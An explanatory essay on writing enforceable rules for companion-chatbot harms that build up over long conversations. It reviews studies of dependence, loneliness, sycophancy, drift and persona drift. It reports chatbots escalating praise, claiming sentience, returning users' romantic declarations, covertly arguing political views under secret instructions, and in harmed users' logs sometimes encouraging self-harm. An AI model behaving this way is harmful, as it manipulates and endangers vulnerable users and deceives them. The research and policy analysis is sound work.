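# Writing enforceable rules about chatbot behavior that emerges only across long conversations

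## What does a rule about a whole conversation have to capture?

A chatbot is a program that answers a person in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which generate each reply from the preceding text, including everything earlier in the conversation. People use chatbots for work, study and, in some cases, company. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions as chatbots for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions" and name Character.AI and Replika as popular examples. Some laws treat such products as a separate category called companion chatbots. Definitions vary by law, but a companion chatbot is roughly one that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user.

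Most safety testing of chatbots evaluates single replies. A tester sends a dangerous request and checks whether the model refuses. This works much better for instructions for making a weapon, where one reply contains all the danger, than for other harms.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), an analysis of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, describes a child who tells a companion chatbot about feeling lonely. The next day the chatbot brings this up, says it missed the child, and promises to stay available. Whenever the child feels misunderstood, the chatbot invites the child back to talk. Few people would object to any one of these messages, and a kind relative might send all of them. But over several months, the child may start taking every upset to the chatbot instead of to a friend or parent.

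A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A session is one continuous conversation, and a user's history is all of that user's sessions. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of turns, within a session or across a history. The child mentions loneliness in one session and the chatbot refers back to it in another, so the pattern appears only in the history. A conversation-level rule is a rule that requires looking at several turns or sessions together to tell whether the chatbot broke it.

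### Dependence, drift and escalating validation

A user is dependent on a chatbot when they struggle to reduce their reliance on it, or when that reliance displaces other people or their own judgment. Dependence is a state of the user, so two children could receive identical messages and only one become dependent.

Researchers therefore look for dependency in the person. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, drew on questionnaires with items such as feeling uneasy or upset when one cannot use a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and graded dependency by how well the user functions without it. Their grades range from mild, where the user checks Claude habitually but copes without it, to severe, where the user cannot get through the day without it. They graded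 attachment on a separate scale, which seems right, since a person can be fond of a chatbot and still manage well without it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, similarly do not count turning to a chatbot for comfort as a problem in itself. They call it overreliance only when the habit becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces the user's autonomy.

Drift is a change in how a chatbot answers the same request, caused by the preceding conversation. A tester can ask the chatbot a question in a fresh session, ask it again after two hundred turns of confiding talk, and compare the answers. Because a chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next anyway, the tester has to repeat this many times under both conditions. Only the model is being tested, so the tester doesn't need to know anything about a user's state of mind.

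Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, give a mathematical version. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Let q_t be the probabilities that the tested model assigns at turn t, and p_t those of a trusted reference model that has read the same conversation. Their measure of drift is

D_t = D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. This differs a little from the before-and-after test, because it compares the chatbot with another model (they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1) instead of with its own earlier answers. It also registers any departure from the reference, good or bad. Dongre and colleagues separate context drift, in which a model loses hold of relevant information, from alignment drift, in which it departs from its intended policies or values.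 A regulator will mostly care about alignment drift. A chatbot that forgets a request for three bullet points has harmed nobody.

Escalating validation is agreement or praise that grows stronger over turns without new grounds for it. Warmer praise for the fifth draft of a story doesn't count if the writer improved it with each revision. The broader research term is sycophancy, which Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) define in *Alignment Without Understanding* as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts or feels. They object that most studies treat sycophancy as a fixed feature of a reply rather than a process between two parties. They note that a chatbot mostly waits for the user to take a position and then agrees with it.

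Escalating validation is thus a property of the exchange, and there is evidence that both sides contribute to it. Sharma and colleagues grouped conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, and most of the groups escalated. In one, users voiced a suspicion of surveillance, the assistant confirmed it, and the users then voiced a larger one. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized chatbots, measured a related loop in conversations with real people. Relationship-seeking by the user predicted relationship-seeking by the model (a coefficient of 0.139), and the model's also predicted the user's, about half as strongly (0.074). Someone who read only the chatbot's half of such a conversation would see the praise increase but would not know whether the user had given the chatbot a reason for it.

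A rule against one kind of problem can miss another. The lonely child may become dependent on a chatbot that has not drifted and has been equally warm since the first day. A regulator who had banned only drift, or only escalating validation, would find no breach.

### What a check of single replies misses

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, describe two kinds of harmful behavior that a test of one prompt and one reply misses. The behavior can be emergent, appearing only after several turns, or compositional, where each reply looks benign but the repetition causes harm.

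*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behavior, includes 229 clear cases of emergence, which are conversations of two to five turns where the opening turn was clean and a violation came later. The conversations were selected for this pattern, so their number doesn't measure how common the problem is. They do show that a test of opening replies can pass a conversation that later goes wrong.

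Checking every reply would often catch emergent behavior, since a reply that encourages self-harm is as easy to recognize at turn forty as at turn one. It would not help the lonely child, because no single reply in that conversation is bad.

It also wouldn't help much with the three patterns. A reply does not contain the user's state, so it cannot reveal dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that classifying a response as empathetic does not show whether it fostered an unhealthy attachment in the user. Drift shows up only when someone compares two answers to the same request. Escalation depends on the order of the replies. If a grader (a person or model that scores replies or conversations against a written rubric) marks each reply separately, shuffling the replies removes the escalation but leaves the marks unchanged.

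Such patterns can be spread thinly across a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out role-play. At least one behavior linked to overreliance occurred in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, so a reviewer who sampled single messages would mostly see ordinary talk. A model's score on isolated requests is also only a rough guide to how it behaves in conversation. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark for young users in China, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.73, yet one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ranked third on single requests and eighth on conversations.

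Reading a whole session is better, but one session is still too short to reveal some harms. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluation within one session systematically under-detects harm that arrives later. They list regret, hardened beliefs, loss of confidence in one's own abilities and gradual over-reliance, all of which may appear days or weeks after the conversation ends. Their argument concerns what tests can detect and does not depend on how common the harm is. A tester who opens a new account and chats for an hour cannot observe behavior that depends on earlier sessions, such as a message about how lonely the tester was yesterday.

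The research has this limit too. Privacy restrictions confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values on the assistant's guidance. They consider their figures probably a lower bound, partly because someone who regrets following advice may never return to that conversation to say so. Even donated histories can be short. Among the 63 participants whose timestamps Nguyen and colleagues could use, the median history spanned a tenth of a day.

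### What an enforceable rule needs

An enforceable rule needs a defined property, a way to observe that property, a threshold, and a party responsible for any breach. "Chatbots must not make lonely children dependent" does not yet specify enough of these to decide a case.

The property a rule covers is hard to define because one term can refer to several behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four that earlier researchers had measured as sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a personal conflict, supporting a user's political views, and failing to question how a user framed a problem. A chatbot could do well on one of these and badly on another, so an operator under a ban on "sycophancy" would not know which to fix.

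A harm that can't be observed directly usually has to be tracked through a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For dependence, a proxy might be a user's repeated failed attempts to stop, or messages about having nobody else to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that even a simple test of replies can serve, once experiments with people have shown that the behavior it detects affects users. Without such evidence, the link between the proxy and the harm is a guess.

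Measurement error matters too. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their automated ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is accurate enough to chart broad trends, but their scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). If the law drew its line between moderate and severe, a one-level error could decide the case.

The threshold is, I think it fair to say on the evidence of Nguyen and colleagues, the hardest part.

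They point out that when people use AI to make decisions, reliance becomes overreliance at a fairly clear point, when the user accepts a wrong output. Emotional support has no wrong answer to identify that point, and a limit on intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. They therefore look for qualities, such as compulsion or exclusivity, instead of an amount.

Even so, a regulator has to choose how many signs make a breach. If one overreliance behavior per conversation were enough, the rule would catch 72 of their 114 conversations, while harm was observable in only 12. A graded scale gives a regulator more possible thresholds. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, built a scale that orders replies from less to more validating, and found that people's trust rose and then fell as validation increased. A regulator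 using this scale would still have to decide at which level the law should step in.

Someone must also be responsible for a breach of the rule. The natural candidate is the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users and bears the legal duty. The operator may have licensed the model from another firm and does not control what users write, but it does choose the memory settings, the instructions to the model and the reminders that bring people back. It is fairer to hold the operator responsible for those choices, and for failing to act on warning signs, than for the inner state of every user.

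### Rules, standards and four targets

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) bases the distinction on timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what someone did. In Kaplow's example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing hazardous substances and leaves the adjudicator to decide which ones count. For the lonely child, a rule might cap how many unprompted invitations to return a chatbot sends a minor each week, and a standard might forbid operators to foster emotional dependence in minors. A conversation-level rule, in the broad sense of "rule", can take either form.

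*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Because a popular chatbot holds so many conversations, deciding once, in advance, what the law requires looks attractive, but lawmakers must know what to write. A cap on invitations to keep talking is easy to check, but it would penalize some harmless messages and miss a chatbot that kept a child talking by other means.

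Kaplow also treats the distinction as a matter of degree. If everyone knows that an adjudicator will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the open standard works almost like a rule. A regulator could use the same approach here by publishing a test for dependence-building behavior and announcing that it will rely on the results.

Rules differ in what they target as well as in how precise they are. For pollution, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, contrast performance-based regulation, which sets a level of emissions, with technology-based regulation, which prescribes the equipment. Chatbot regulation has to split performance into what the chatbot writes and what happens to the user, because one can be acceptable when the other is not.

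| Target | What the rule governs | A version for the lonely child |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Features of the product | The chatbot may not carry a minor's emotional disclosures into later sessions |
| Output | What the chatbot writes | The chatbot may not repeatedly tell a minor that it missed them |
| Outcome | What happens to users | No more than a set share of young users may score as dependent on a named questionnaire |
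| Process | What the operator does about risk | The operator must test for dependence, monitor for it after release and act on what it finds |

A design rule is the easiest to inspect, but it can remove something useful. Roeingh points out that a chatbot without memory would also forget that a child had disclosed suicidal thoughts the evening before. Checking an output rule requires only transcripts, though they must span multiple sessions if the rule counts repetition. An outcome rule targets the harm most directly, but it requires evidence about users, whose lives the operator only partly influences.

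Process rules, which the literature calls management-based regulation, require the regulator to know less. According to *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which draws on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they can work well where firms differ and regulators find the results hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for companion chatbots. The same article warns that these rules can leave it unclear what good management is. An operator could run every required test and file every report without changing the chatbot, unless the rule also specifies what the operator must do when the test results are bad.

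## What harm builds up over weeks of chatbot use, and how strong is the evidence?

Only studies that follow people for weeks or months can link a proxy to a harm that builds up, and about a dozen have appeared since early 2025. Chatbots that act like friends make people somewhat more attached to them. The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier or worsens their well-being is weaker. Some studies found small effects, and several trials found none.

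### Two month-long trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (a daily personal prompt, a daily impersonal prompt or anything the person liked). Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how participants would have fared over the month without one.

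Four questionnaires measured the outcomes. Two covered loneliness and time spent with other people. The third measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The fourth covered problematic use, which is excessive or compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life.

The differences between the assigned groups were small, and most were not alarming. With time of use held constant, people who used the expressive voice scored lower on dependence than people who typed (a coefficient of −0.11). People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06). The assigned topics did change what people talked about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second analysis of the same trial, classified 43.1%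 of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the free-choice group.

The more worrying result is that people who spent more minutes a day with the chatbot ended the month lonelier (0.03), more dependent (0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04), and they socialized less (−0.05). But participants chose how long to use it rather than being assigned a time. Most used it little, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and under 28 for the heaviest user. Dependence was also low after the first week, at 1.45 on the five-point scale. Fang and colleagues' trial therefore provides little evidence about somebody who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

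Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behavior much more precisely. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship by expressing emotion, claiming life experience and showing investment in the user. They added this direction at strengths, λ, between −1 (cold and formal) and +1 (very warm). They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks, and participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomly assigned emotional or political topics, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions.

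In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than the relationship-avoiding ones, and by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But separation distress, a sign of attachment measured as sadness when conversations ended, averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month. People who had used those versions also had a stronger desire for future AI companionship (5.8 points).

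Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder about leaving it, a combination they treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this combination. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

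Distress rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so part of the pattern may come from the study ending. Relationship-seeking also made no detectable difference on standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.) That is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average harm from the warmer versions over one month, at least compared with the colder ones.

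People who discussed emotional topics did slightly worse than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their reliance also grew, and the gap in reliance between the two groups widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This is one of the few results in which something resembling dependence builds up gradually and researchers randomly assigned its cause.

### Are heavy users lonelier because of the chatbot?

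If heavy chatbot users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have given them more reason to talk to it, or something else, such as a breakup, may have caused both.

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let Y(h) be the loneliness a person would report after a month of using a chatbot for h minutes a day. A dose-response curve gives the average of this over everybody, for each value of h:

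E[Y(h)].

If people choose their own minutes, H, researchers instead observe

E[Y(h) | H = h],

which is the average among those who happened to choose h. The two are equal if a person's choice of minutes tells us nothing about how lonely they would be at that level of use. That is hard to believe of companion chatbots.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. This helps, but it doesn't account for someone whose relationship ends in week two and who then becomes both lonelier and more talkative. Randomly assigning the voice doesn't solve the problem either, because the voice itself changed how long people used the chatbot. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so someone who spends six minutes a day is a keen user of the text version but a typical user of the voice version. Comparing the two versions at equal minutes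 therefore compares different sorts of people, which also weakens the favorable result for voice.

Following people for longer at least shows whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four countries over twelve months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, 979 answered all of them, and 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any given time. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later.

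Folk and Dunn found both halves of this loop when they used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. A regulator who based an outcome rule on one of these measures could find a harm that would not show up with the other.

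In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people are more likely to be looking for company, and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing. But people who used the chatbot heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still heavy users at the end reported lower wellbeing. These indirect links were tiny, with standardized coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03.

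Zhang and colleagues think chatbots displace human company, and their data fit this. Heavier use was associated with less time spent with people in person (−0.17), which was associated with lower wellbeing. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have stopped seeing friends before they turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the sample had also dropped out by then, and if the people doing worst were the most likely to drop out, the true association could be larger.

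### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can't ethically make people use a companion for hours a day, so one way to test for harm is to pay people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, using a browser extension to block the assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person, but their general wellbeing did not change detectably.

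This is the best evidence so far that chatbot use can itself cause some loneliness, because the people who stopped were chosen at random. But participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%), although Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. People could also join only if they would accept $40 a week to stop, which probably excluded those who would have found stopping hardest.

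About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If the loss of these exchanges accounts for the loneliness, a rule about manipulative or clingy messages would not prevent it, because the harm would come from useful answers that save people from asking someone else.

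### Null and favorable results

Other trials compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who did something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to at least ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games for 21 days. Loneliness (measured on a 20-item scale) and social health (measured on an 18-item scale) were about the same in both groups. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

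With only about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. It is still evidence against three weeks with a companion doing large damage to an ordinary adult.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those people reported a greater impact on their relationships. This doesn't show that vulnerable users were harmed, because the measure of impact ignored direction. A person who thought the chatbot had helped their friendships counted the same as one who thought it had hurt them.

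In a University of British Columbia trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a fellow student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, but it improved students' mood after each chat. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that most of the students weren't very lonely at the start. The researchers warn against reading the result as evidence that chatbots do harm.

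In some experiments, companion chatbots reduced loneliness. In one week-long experiment, people who talked to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely after each session, by about 6 points out of 100 on average. On four of the seven days, they were also less lonely afterward than people who had only answered the study's questions. This is relief within the hour, which can occur without any change over a month. Kirk and colleagues found much the same: relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood during a conversation, but the lift shrank over the weeks and no lasting benefit followed. A well-designed product may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students at several institutions, found that positive feelings increased but negative feelings did not improve.

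A rule that cut everyone's use would therefore deprive some users of a real, if short-lived, comfort. The existing trials mostly can't show whether very isolated people, who have fewer strangers to text, would lose more.

### Do small pushes add up?

Conversation-level rules assume that something can be harmless once and harmful after many repetitions. Two experiments from 2026 bear on this directly.

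In the first study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social life than the neutral group. It scored 5.51 on a seven-point scale and the neutral group scored 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before, but they had moved closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family.

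That shift in preference appeared early and then stayed about the same, so a regulator might be able to catch it with a test lasting a few sessions. But people in the sycophantic group felt better understood as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster than it did in the neutral group. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so the growth can't have come from the chatbot getting to know them.

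*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a three-week sycophancy study in which people increasingly asked a sycophantic chatbot to interpret or judge their lives (a correlation with time of 0.62, p = 0.03). When the researchers directly compared this trend with the trend for a balanced chatbot, they found no sign of a difference (p = 0.99). The rise with the balanced chatbot was smaller and not statistically significant, which is easy to mistake for evidence that sycophancy caused the increase.

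The second experiment tested political persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

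Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Seven weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect grew.

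One reason is that people had so little exposure. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Velez and colleagues were still able to test whether more exposure had a larger effect. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would have to raise the subject. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further.

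This is a good reason not to assume that repetition turns a weak influence into a strong one, but it's less informative about companions. A passing remark about economic policy turns up once in thirty conversations, while a companion's warmth can be in every reply. People also came to the chatbot for other things, whereas a lonely child goes to a companion for the very thing that may cause dependence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is a closer comparison, and the effects it found were still modest.

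A companion that remembers people might have stronger effects than either of these, but the evidence on memory is limited. Kirk and colleagues found that, over four weeks, memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but changed little else. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, did find that personalized models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

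### Conversations that went badly wrong

Averages can hide a small group that fares much worse. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A trial of a thousand ordinary adults may include hardly any such users.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from those users' families. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. Journalists had already written about several of the users, and one had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

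The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusional belief, a suicidal thought, a declaration of love, or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. A language model labeled every message, reading the three messages before it for context. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

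Moore and colleagues also estimated how long a conversation continued after each kind of message. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.

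The logs don't show whether a chatbot's declaration of love kept a user talking or a user who was already absorbed drew it out. They also don't show how common such cases are, since everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Without comparable logs from heavy users who were fine, nobody can say whether 70% sycophancy is unusual or is how these chatbots talked to everyone. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

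The labels are also rough. The language model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of a test sample, and agreement was barely better than chance on the code for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe these 19 cases and can't sort delusional conversations from others. A regulator could use the codes to decide what to look for, but couldn't treat a high count as proof that a user came to harm.

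### Is there a dose-response curve?

A legal limit on exposure, such as a daily cap on minutes, would ideally be based on evidence of how much harm each amount of use causes. Researchers have studied several kinds of exposure but randomly assigned participants to only some of them.

| Dose | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day, from about 1 to 28 (Fang and colleagues) | No | More minutes went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use |
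| Fourteen days without AI assistants, against one (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Usual daily minutes before giving up AI (Zhao and colleagues) | No | No relation to how much loneliness fell |
| Strength of relationship-seeking, at five levels (Kirk and colleagues) | Yes | Attachment highest at a moderate level |
| One session, against a month of them (Kirk and colleagues) | No | After a month, about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot |
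| Predicted openings for covert persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | No | No larger effect with more openings |

No study shows how harm varies with hours of use well enough for a legislature to set a limit. Fang and colleagues came closest by measuring minutes of use, but participants chose their own minutes. Zhao and colleagues randomized use itself, but they compared only two levels of use, and heavier users did not benefit more from stopping. Loneliness did fall further among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Years of habit may matter more than minutes per day, in which case a daily cap would limit the wrong quantity.

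Only Kirk and colleagues provide a real dose-response curve, in which the dose is how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship (λ). Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot too much. A simple ceiling would therefore work badly. A limit of 0.8, for example, would forbid the versions people find off-putting and allow the ones they get most attached to. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models for relationship-seeking and estimated that the median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28, below the peak, where attachment is still rising. A regulator could set a limit on that score, but the study doesn't establish a level at which harm begins, because the curve shows where attachment is greatest and the trial detected no damage to health from relationship-seeking.

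The questionnaires are a further obstacle, because nobody has yet shown which score on any of them predicts that a person will lose friends, work or sleep. Fang and colleagues measured dependence on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, with no cutoff above which a person counts as dependent. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting from the chatbot, and checked it against behavior by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye. The 44% who did so had reported far more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). That supports the measure, but a longer goodbye is hardly harmful in itself.

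The randomized trials also recruited adults, including university students, whereas laws such as the proposed EU KIDS Act target minors. A trial could support a cap if it assigned consenting heavy users to several daily limits for some months and tracked them with a scale whose cutoff clinicians had already tested. Zhao and colleagues have shown that blocking software and modest payments can get most people to comply for two weeks.

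## Why does a chatbot's behavior change as a conversation grows longer?

A chatbot's model doesn't usually learn anything during a conversation. Its parameters, the numbers set in training, stay fixed, and only the text it reads changes. Before each reply, the operator's software assembles a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any stored notes about the user, and the conversation so far. Together these form the model's context. If s is the system prompt, m the notes, u_i the user's messages and y_i the chatbot's replies, the model draws its reply at turn t from

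P(y_t | s, m, u_1, y_1, …, u_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, u_t).

Suppose the lonely child's companion answers the first message very warmly. That answer is part of the context at turn 2, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue in the same manner. By turn 50, the context contains forty-nine of the model's own warm replies, while an instruction in s to encourage offline friendships is a tiny fraction of the text. Training may already have made agreeable replies more likely. If the software saves a note that the child likes to be comforted, m carries the pattern into the next session.

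In an ordinary conversation all of this happens at once, so researchers have to hold some parts fixed to learn how much the others matter.

### The chatbot's own earlier replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as coding and math.

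Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set, replacing the model's original reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by 0.068. The gain therefore came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the text.

Some conversations changed much more than the average. The researchers picked 237 in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Rerunning a failed conversation sometimes helps too, but editing helped more in the one model they checked, Qwen3-14B. A single early reply can sometimes decide how a conversation ends, at least for tasks with right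 answers. The effect on warmth or praise could be larger or smaller.

### Instructions that lose their hold

Researchers first measured this problem in models that are now old. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight turns. At every turn, the researchers also asked one copy a fixed test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed its prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's.

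They suspected the attention mechanism, through which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier piece of text. These weights add up to 1. If α_{t,i} is the weight on piece i when the model writes piece t, and the system prompt takes up the first n pieces, the prompt's share is

π(t) = α_{t,1} + α_{t,2} + … + α_{t,n}.

In a smaller Llama 2 model, this share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The drop and the drift could occur together without one causing the other, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. However, they found that artificially raising the prompt's share helped the model follow the prompt.

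*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work in which compliance with instructions also fell across several model designs as conversations grew longer. Repeating the instruction can fix this. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B began exceeding a word limit at turn 2 and stayed within it again as soon as a reminder restated it at turn 4.

### Persona drift

Persona drift is a change in the character a model presents. Training gives most chatbots a default character, the helpful assistant, even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, a project involving Anthropic researchers, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They then subtracted the average activity for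 the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

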